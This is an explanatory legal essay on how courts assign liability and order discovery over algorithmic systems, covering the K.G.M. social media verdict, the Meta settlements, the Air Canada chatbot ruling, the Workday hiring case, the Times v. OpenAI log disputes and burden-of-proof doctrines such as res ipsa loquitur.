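The young woman in Los Angeles, known in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial and testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Her lawyers concentrated on features that kept her on the platforms: an endless feed, videos that start by themselves, and recommendations chosen to hold her attention. She did not argue that the companies had spoken to her.

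The plaintiff sued for negligence, although people often describe the case as one about a defective product. Kuhl had earlier dismissed most of the young plaintiffs' claims but let them proceed on negligence, according to MediaPost's *Teens Can Sue Platforms Over Social Media Addiction, Judge Rules*. The trial therefore did not settle whether an app is a "product". The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) notes that jurors did not need advanced engineering knowledge, because they had to apply only the ordinary duty to act reasonably.

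Before the trial, Meta, Google, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Snap asked for summary judgment. They argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims because the feed could have harmed K.G.M. only through the posts it contained. Judge Kuhl denied their motions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). She accepted that endless scrolling had led K.G.M. to posts that may have hurt her, but she did not think this protected the feature. Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because the injury would not have happened without someone else's content.

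Similarly, when parents sue because their child drowned in an unfenced swimming pool, their complaint is about the missing fence, even though the child couldn't have drowned without the water.

Kuhl dealt with the First Amendment similarly. She distinguished *Moody*, reasoning that endless scrolling, unlike a publisher's choice of what to include in a collection, affects how people use the app whatever the posts are about. Whether the features or the posts had injured K.G.M. was a question of fact, and she had testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling interfered with her sleep.

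Meta asked Kuhl to rule separately that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred any claim of harm from "recommended content". She refused because California procedure does not allow a judge to dispose of part of a negligence claim in this way. Her ruling therefore allowed a jury to hear about recommendations but left open the hardest question, which is when a company can be liable for them.

### What the jurors found

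On March 25, 2026, the jury decided against Meta and YouTube over both the design or operation of their apps and the failure to warn. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta had failed to give an adequate warning and that this failure was a substantial factor. They gave the same answers about YouTube in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) summarized the result as negligence "for failing to warn", while other accounts emphasized the design of the apps.

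The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. On punitive damages, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* records that the jurors found clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both companies.

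None of these answers identifies the feature that caused the harm. The jurors could have blamed notifications, autoplay, the recommendations or all of them together, so a designer would learn little from the verdict about what to change.

The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, and she refused on June 9. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she relied partly on her repeated instructions to the jury not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." She reached the same conclusion about YouTube. K.G.M.'s lawyers, in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quote her as finding that Meta had also shown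 "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety.

A judge reviewing a verdict asks only whether the evidence was sufficient to support it, so Kuhl did not have to agree with the jury. Her view of Section 230 is more open to reversal on appeal because it is a question of law. Both companies said they would appeal. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, Goldman says an appeal could leave the trials "entirely vaporized".

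### New Mexico and the states

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, New Mexico's attorney general won a much larger sum from Meta on a different theory. The jury decided whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors counted one violation for each person under 18 who had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

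That verdict concerns what Meta told people, so it does little to settle whether a company is responsible for what its algorithm does. The second part of the case did involve the algorithm. The state claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. The judge heard that claim without a jury in May and ruled for the state on August 6. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) gives the total for the two parts as $942 million.

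The New Mexico findings are unusual because the judge described a recommender after hearing sworn testimony. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that recommenders rank items according to goals their developers set. The judge found that Meta designed features to maximize engagement and that those features harmed teenagers. He quoted a June 2023 internal presentation that described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

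This fuller record supported the *Taamneh* description of recommendation algorithms as indifferent to content, but made that indifference look much worse, because Meta had measured the results of applying the same rule to every user. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with whatever interests them, including little girls. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26% of the people Meta recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a 2020 chat, an employee attributed 80% of the prohibited connections between adults and minors to People You May Know, a feature that suggests contacts.

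The evidence on mental health is less direct. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He relied partly on a 2023 survey and adjusted for other causes it recorded. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it. However, another expert, Jean Twenge, cited experiments in which people who cut back felt less lonely and depressed. Ward's figure also covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms. The judge noted that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. He concluded that Meta had contributed significantly to the mental health crisis and had to address it only to the extent of its contribution.

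In a larger federal case, thousands of people, school districts and states had sued Meta. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred claims about some features but not others, and Meta appealed at once instead of waiting for a verdict. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* on August 10, 2026, ruling that Section 230 gives no immunity from a lawsuit. Meta had relied on the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Nguyen replied that Congress uses explicit words when it wants to spare someone a trial. She did not decide whether Section 230 covered any of Meta's features.

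The states' trial began on August 18 and lasted eight days before Meta settled. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced payments of up to $17 billion over ten years. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that $12 billion is certain and the rest depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting similar terms. For users under 18, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to six in the morning, and the option of a feed without algorithmic personalization. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

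The size of the settlement suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but no court found it liable to those states. The privacy group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal Meta research they had obtained in discovery, and that the suits by individuals and school districts continue.

### Design and content in a learned ranking

Kuhl's distinction, like Nowak's in the Buffalo case, is easiest to apply to late-night notifications, which wake a child regardless of their content. Autoplay removes the pause when she might have stopped watching. Endless scrolling is a little harder, because people close an app when its content bores them. The companies argued that K.G.M. had stayed for the content and not for the "scroll mechanism", according to *Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable for Harm* (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026).

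A learned ranking is harder still, since all it does is choose posts. Suppose one girl loses sleep because the system has learned to show her another dance video whenever she is about to leave. A second girl develops an eating disorder because the same model, with the same objective and code, has learned that she lingers on dieting videos and shows her more of them. If both had been shown cooking videos instead, the first girl would still have lost sleep if she liked them just as much, but the second might have stayed well.

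The two cases differ in the injury, so a judge can't permanently classify a feature such as ranking as "design" or "content". She would have to ask, for each kind of harm, whether it depended on what the posts were about. K.G.M. claimed both kinds. Nunez and colleagues report that she complained of compulsive use and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The dysmorphia is much harder to separate from what she saw. The jurors gave a single figure for all her injuries. Kuhl had told them not to consider content, but no one can check how they followed that instruction for an injury that may have depended on content.

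For evidence, Meta could give a randomly chosen group of teenagers the non-personalized feed and compare their sleep and mood with those of teenagers who keep the personalized one. This would measure the whole effect of personalization, including the effect of seeing different posts. Researchers could then look only at teenagers whose personalized feeds contained little about dieting or self-harm. If they also slept worse than similar teenagers with the non-personalized feed, the lost sleep would be hard to blame on that material. For eating disorders, the same comparison might show that the ranking did harm by finding particular posts, and Section 230 gives Meta its strongest defense against claims of that kind.

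A court could also draw the line by looking at the system's objective instead of its results. A company decides to reward engagement before it knows which posts the system will favor, and a plaintiff can criticize that decision without mentioning any particular post. Narayanan's testimony in New Mexico fits this approach, since he described several other things that Meta could optimize for. He suggested that Meta could ask users more often what they value, or measure the effects of a change over a longer period, and both suggestions apply to posts of every kind. But he also suggested optimizing for educational goals, and a court that ordered this would be telling a publisher what to promote.

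Even when a claim is about engineering, holding a company liable for an objective can therefore lead to control over speech once the court chooses a remedy. Offering a non-personalized feed avoids most of this problem because it favors no subject. Meta also accepted this option voluntarily, so no judge had to decide whether the government could have imposed it.

AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* argues that the plaintiff's lawyers got around both Section 230 and the First Amendment by presenting speech services as defective goods. Goldman, quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, worries about people who benefit from social media and had no voice in the trial. That concern applies less to notifications and overnight use than to recommendations.

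### A risk score that was not a product

An earlier case shows how the argument from design can fail when the system's output is advice. In 2017 New Jersey judges began using the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had developed. Police arrested Jules Black for possessing a gun as a felon, and a judge released him. According to the complaint, he murdered Christian Rodgers within days. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute, arguing that the score was defective because it had failed to identify Black as dangerous.

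In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the score was not a product. The judges used a standard definition that covers physical goods sold commercially and other things distributed and used in a similar way. The foundation had not sold the score commercially, and the judges saw it as information and guidance rather than something like a physical object. They warned that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns. June Rodgers argued that a faulty score made the whole pretrial release system unsafe, but the statute covers defective products, not everything that fails to achieve its purpose.

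*Rodgers* is a limited precedent because the opinion is nonbinding, it interprets one state's statute, and the foundation gave its tool away to public officials, who could ignore it. A company that sells software to millions of consumers is in a different position. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *Rodgers* also does not address negligence, the claim on which K.G.M. won.

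*Rodgers* could still weaken Tawainna Anderson's strict liability claim against TikTok, which is before courts in the same circuit. The Third Circuit held in her case that a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, so TikTok can cite *Rodgers* for the proposition that expression is not a product. *Rodgers* would not control the outcome, because she sued under Pennsylvania law, but the more firmly her lawyers describe the feed as speech, the harder it becomes for them to call it a defective product.

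### Systems that speak or act for a company

These difficulties mostly disappear when a company uses a system to give customers information on its behalf. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page on the site stated. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

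In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

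Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada had told him nothing about it. He held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness as well as a false statement. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, though he had little evidence either way apart from the wrong answer. That finding was fair because the airline had offered no evidence, but it would be less convincing against a company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that wrong answers were very rare. A court can ask whether an employee who misinformed a customer was careless, but a chatbot can't be careless, so the court has to examine how the company chose, tested and supervised it. Rivers did not examine this, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

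In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the question is whether the company that supplied a system is also responsible for its behavior. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

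Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the central claims proceed. Federal discrimination law treats an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Under this theory the agent is Workday, since software has no legal duties. Lin thought that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". The theory does not cover the maker of a spreadsheet program, because an employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet has delegated nothing to that company.

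Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Disparate impact suits cases about opaque systems because neither side has to begin by explaining an individual rejection. A plaintiff can start by comparing how often the system rejects older and younger applicants. The company can then defend the practice, for instance by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

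In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants over 40 whom Workday's platform had screened since September 2020. Workday had objected that employers use its tools in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants shared the question of whether its AI recommendations disadvantage older people. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July 2025 Lin ruled that the group included people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched it on.

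Neither order establishes that the tools are biased. The provisional ruling lets lawyers notify other applicants and gather evidence, and Lin could reverse it if the tools turned out to work too differently across employers. To prove his claim, Mobley needs the ages and results of the people the software scored, and Workday and its customers hold those records.

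## Who must disclose, and who loses when the facts stay hidden

Mobley's lawyers asked for those records. Workday replied that they belonged to its customers, although they were stored on Workday's servers. The lawyers subpoenaed the customers, who told them to ask Workday. Cen and colleagues describe this dispute and another over the data Workday had used to check one screening tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The judge accepted this, even though Workday had stated in a fact sheet that it had run statistical tests for bias on the tool.

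A plaintiff who can't prove an element of her claim normally loses. That is fair enough after a car collision, when each driver can photograph the cars, but in a dispute over an AI system one side may hold nearly all the evidence. Judges who accept tested outputs usually leave the burden of proof where it was, so Chubbs had to explain what his expert would gain from the code before the expert could see it. Judges who require that a person can check the system are more willing to hold the missing evidence against the side that keeps it secret. Judges disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove how a system failed when only the defendant can find out.

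### Evidence needed to get evidence

Federal judges order discovery of material that is relevant to a claim and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, they weigh the stakes, the burden of producing the material, and each side's resources and access to information. The person asking must first show relevance, which leads to the same "Catch-22" that New Jersey's judges eased for defendants in facial recognition cases. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company controls the evidence and can also demand reasons for disclosure that only the evidence would supply.

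Hidden facts are a problem for plaintiffs from the complaint onward. Mobley's complaint survived partly because one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, which suggested that no person had read his application. He would have had less to allege if the software had held the message until morning.

Stewart's survey of disputes over automated decisions suggests that cases also take longer when people have no access to evidence. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still ongoing, compared with 31 of the 140 in which people had some access. Part of the gap may be due to newer cases that had not yet reached discovery.

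Cen and colleagues list seven things that a company usually has and its challenger lacks:

| Advantage | What the company has | What a challenger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and a way to run the system | Try new inputs and compare the outputs |
| Data | Training and test data | Search for her own work, or for groups the data leave out |
| Documentation | Design records and internal test reports | Learn what the designers intended and knew |
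| Logs | Records of what the system did after release | Find the disputed event and count similar ones |
| Expertise | Staff who know the system | Make precise requests and rebut technical claims |
| Computing power | Enough hardware for large tests | Repeat a test thousands of times |
| Infrastructure | In-house tools for searching and testing | Finish in days what would otherwise take months |

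Public debate has focused on the first four, but a plaintiff who receives a huge file and lacks the hardware or staff to analyze it may be no better off than before.

According to the study, one kind of access can often replace another. A plaintiff who can't get a model's weights may learn as much from running the model many times and reading its logs. A company that fears exposing its source code could hand over its design records and test results instead. Whether a substitute works depends on the legal claim. Workday offered Mobley the data from which one of its models had learned to represent job skills. Those data might show what the model learned from, but not how often it turned down applicants over 40.

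### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues turn this into a test that a judge could apply when the two sides can't agree. The judge first compares what each side has in all seven categories. The request for more access fails if the person could already prove her claim with what she has, or if she couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

The second step asks whether the request is proportionate. The judge works out the minimum access that would let the person reproduce the elements of her legal claim, and then compares two ratios:

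benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the person would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. The risk is what the company could lose, adjusted for how likely that loss is.

In the paper's example, a publisher has several outputs in which a language model reproduced its paywalled articles. The developer says the model was only predicting ordinary journalistic phrases. The minimum access is permission to query the developer's models and see how many articles they reproduce. If this is worth $200,000 to the publisher and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $50,000, the ratio is 4. If searching the training data is worth $2 million to the publisher and the developer's expected loss is $400,000, the ratio is 5 and the search passes. If a full copy of the training data is worth $3 million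 to the publisher and the developer's expected loss is $10 million, the ratio is 0.3 and the copy fails.

In the third step, the company may propose a less risky alternative, as long as it does the same job and its ratio is no worse. For example, the publisher might want to query models released before and after an article appeared, because if only the later ones can reproduce the article, prediction is a poor explanation for the match. A company that has retired its old models could offer a search of the training data instead. It could even keep everything secret and accept an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company.

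The first and third steps would improve many discovery hearings. The second is flawed because the cost of replicating something is a poor measure of how much it would prove. If a model cost $100 million to train, its weights would count as a benefit of $100 million, and a request for them would pass even with an expected loss of $25 million. Yet the publisher might learn very little from the weights. Cen and colleagues expect such a request to fail, so they seem to mean usefulness as evidence, which would be a better measure. Judges would also depend on the company for most of the figures on risk.

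### The Times and OpenAI's records

*The New York Times v. Microsoft*, filed in December 2023 against Microsoft and OpenAI, shows how long a fight over access can last even between well-funded opponents. The newspaper says OpenAI copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduces them for users. To prove how much was copied and reproduced, the Times needs OpenAI's records of which articles were in the training data and how often ChatGPT repeated them.

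In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. It offered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers on which the newspapers' experts could search the data themselves. On November 14, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the experts could no longer use the results to determine where the newspapers' articles had been used. OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the sandbox.

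The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, and OpenAI called the request unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed on a search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words. The search will miss paraphrases, but OpenAI now does more of the work.

The dispute over the chat logs lasted longer. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI's broad duty to keep new logs ended that September.

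Wang next ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected to this order and to a second one that gave the same chats to a group of authors. It wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein sided with Wang in January 2026. In March Wang added 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also found that OpenAI's witness on these subjects "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

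The witness testified again in April. In July the Times and the other news publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI could search its training data and logs all along, had already searched them for the publishers' articles, and had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury that the logs contained substantial copying. OpenAI replied that these were routine discovery practices and that the plaintiffs had mischaracterized events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

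By October, OpenAI was itself relying on the sample. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI could argue that copying was this rare only because the sample included chats unrelated to the newspapers. If it had produced just the relevant chats, as it had proposed, nobody could have calculated the rate.

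However, the sample behind this figure undercounts copying if people who got articles out of ChatGPT deleted their chats more often than others did. Counting only verbatim outputs also leaves out close paraphrases. Running the same count on the 88 million older logs would show how much the filter matters. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November.

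### When the defendant says that a person decided

Other defendants argue that the system's workings are irrelevant because an employee made the decision. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families say the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care after hospital stays. The insurer's documents had promised that physicians and other clinical staff would make such decisions, so the surviving claims are for breach of contract.

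UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators may approve coverage, but only the 122 or so physicians employed as medical directors may deny it. The plaintiffs allege that managers expected staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. If that is true, a physician could sign every denial without really making the decision.

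The insurer first tried to limit discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). She ruled on the rest in the same court's *Order* (2026) of March 9. UnitedHealth has to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, and whether they meant it to supplant physicians. It also has to disclose:

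- the names of the people who developed it
- the reviews by its internal AI board
- the savings it expected on this kind of care
- the performance evaluations and pay of the staff who recommend care

Elkins refused to order disclosure of the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim.

This division is sensible and fits the idea that the legal claim should determine the access. The promise was about who would decide, so emails about targets matter more than code. The order would be much less useful to a patient who claimed that the predictions were medically wrong. The plaintiffs' alleged error rate of 90% covers only denials that patients appealed, and they say only 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other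 9,980.

It would be more useful to know how often the medical directors departed from nH Predict's projected date before and after the alleged 1% target. UnitedHealth got an extra month to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In September, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (the court's *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

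In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the same defense could block a class action. Two Black homeowners say that State Farm's software for detecting fraud and routing claims subjects Black customers to more scrutiny. A survey of about 800 policyholders found that white customers were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month, and that Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm replies that individual employees handle each claim at their own discretion. Under *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), customers generally can't sue as a group over many separate decisions by different people.

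The magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, which confirmed that it had nearly two dozen tools, but its lawyers objected when witnesses were asked how the tools worked. Cen and colleagues report that the company then asked the court to decide, on that record alone, whether the customers could sue as a group. The court refused in June 2025 and let discovery continue.

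The next phase could show whether software or employees caused the delays, if State Farm produces each tool's output for each claim. The lawyers could compare how long Black and white customers waited, first among claims the software had flagged and then among those it hadn't. If waiting times were equal within each group, the flagging would explain the overall gap. If Black customers still waited longer, employees or something else would be part of the cause.

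In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the argument that a person had made the decision was enough to end the Federal Court's inquiry. Canada had refused a study permit after an officer used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applications into rows and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The applicants argued that this format limited the officer's judgment. The court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way to display information, and so found the officer's working notes "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all". Immigration officials had deleted the spreadsheets, as they did every day. The judge said this might not be best practice but did not order them to stop.

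The court never tested whether the display affected the decision. Officials could test this by giving some officers the full applications and others only the Chinook rows for the same people, and comparing refusal rates. If the rates differed, it would be hard to call the tool immaterial, even though a human made every decision.

### Cost, secrecy and other people's privacy

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these requests. A defendant that would win at trial may settle because discovery costs more than the claim is worth, and the plaintiffs then gain from the expense rather than the merits. The News Plaintiffs count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their dispute with OpenAI, and a small developer could not afford that much litigation. Elkins also accepted some of UnitedHealth's objections and refused to order the company to produce all its employees' disciplinary records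 or its general financial data.

Judges often have to rely on a company's own account of how burdensome disclosure would be. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, the judge refused access to raw data used in a late stage of training because a Meta paper had described the data as "massive". Meta's witness also testified that the company couldn't find evidence of what an employee had downloaded from a pirate library, but Meta later produced the employee's logs.

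Secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing some kinds of evidence than others. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model, so one leak could destroy much of its value. Protective orders reduce that risk but can't undo a leak. An old test report is worth far less to a rival and may prove more in court.

Privacy is the hardest objection to dismiss because the users are not parties and mostly don't know about the case. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI told Wang that courts don't let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". Removing names may not hide who the users are, since people describe their illnesses, jobs and families in their chats. A neutral expert could have searched the logs on OpenAI's machines and reported only counts and the matching passages. That would have protected users better than handing over the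 chats, without leaving the search to OpenAI.

### Rules that let a person win without seeing inside

Disclosure can't help if nobody kept the evidence or nobody can interpret it. The law then needs a rule about who loses, and several rules favor the injured person. Suppose a courier company uses a manufacturer's delivery robot, which is steered by a neural network. The robot leaves its path and hits a woman waiting at a bus stop, breaking her hip. Two people saw it happen, but even the manufacturer's engineers can't explain why the robot turned. If she has to identify a careless act or a safer design, she will probably lose.

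*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. It goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. The injured person traditionally has to show that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury, and that she did not cause it herself. In most American states the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to.

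The woman at the bus stop easily meets the last condition. Control is harder to show, because the manufacturer can blame the courier's maintenance and the courier can blame the manufacturer's software. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's highest court let a patient injured under anesthetic use the rule against everyone who had treated him, but courts have seldom gone that far outside medicine. The manufacturer can also argue that a neural network sometimes makes mistakes however carefully people train it. The woman could answer that a careful company would have added a separate sensor to stop the motors before a collision.

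Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury doesn't have to decide whether the manufacturer was careful. It can infer that a product was defective when sold, without identifying the defect, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. In 2013 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to let a case go forward over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the driver's experts could not identify the exact software fault. The woman could use the doctrine against the manufacturer, since a delivery robot should not drive into someone who is standing still. She would have to address other explanations, such as a passerby's shove or a bad repair by the courier. A later software update could also make it hard to show that the defect existed at the time of sale.

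An adverse inference applies when evidence has disappeared. Suppose the woman's lawyer wrote to the courier on day 10, but the courier still overwrote the robot's video after 30 days. The courier should have kept the video. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the judge finds that the courier was merely careless, she can order only what is needed to repair the harm to the woman's case, such as barring the courier from claiming that the video would have cleared it. If the judge finds that the courier meant to deprive the woman of the video, she can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavorable to the courier. The News Plaintiffs invoke both parts of this rule against OpenAI. Proving intent can require more evidence from the other side, though outsiders sometimes recover lost data themselves, as an expert did with crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

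The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further than these American rules and expressly covers software, including AI. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so no court has yet decided a case under it. Once an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts have nothing like American discovery.

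The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm

If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that it is likely, and the court presumes the rest. The company can rebut all of these presumptions and keeps its other defenses, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

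With two witnesses and her medical records, the woman could probably get an order for the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume a defect. If it handed over everything and still couldn't explain the turn, she could argue that driving into a bus stop was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer would then have to show, for instance, that someone had pushed the robot.

All these rules work best when a failure is easy to recognize. They help much less when an AI system misses a tumor, because good radiologists miss some too, and a system advertised as finding 95% of tumors is performing as promised if it misses one in 20. The patient would need to show that the system should have caught hers. The Directive also covers only injuries to people and damage to their property or data, so it would not help Mobley or the Times.

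### What would show where the burden belongs

Much of this disagreement depends on how often accidents of a given kind result from a defect or carelessness, and nobody has published that rate for most AI systems. Suppose investigators examined 100 collisions like the one at the bus stop and traced 80 to a defect. If injured people could rarely prove the defect themselves, the ordinary burden of proof would leave victims in most of those 80 cases without compensation. A presumption would compensate them and hold the manufacturer wrongly liable in at most 20 cases, or fewer if the manufacturer could rebut the presumption in some of them. If investigators traced only 20 collisions to a defect, the presumption would do more harm than good unless manufacturers could usually rebut it.

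*Res ipsa loquitur* and the malfunction doctrine both depend on what "ordinarily" causes an accident. At present, a jury has to guess or rely on the company's own figures. Regulators could find out by investigating a random sample of accidents with full access to the logs.

Each rule also affects what companies record. If a company must disclose its bias tests but faces no penalty for having none, it has a reason not to test. In a Connecticut case about CrimSAFE, a program that screens tenants for criminal records, the company had noted applicants' race only if the program found a record. As Cen and colleagues point out, no disclosure order could have produced a racial comparison with the other applicants. A presumption against companies that can't produce basic records would give them a reason to keep such records, but it could also lead them to collect sensitive data they otherwise wouldn't.

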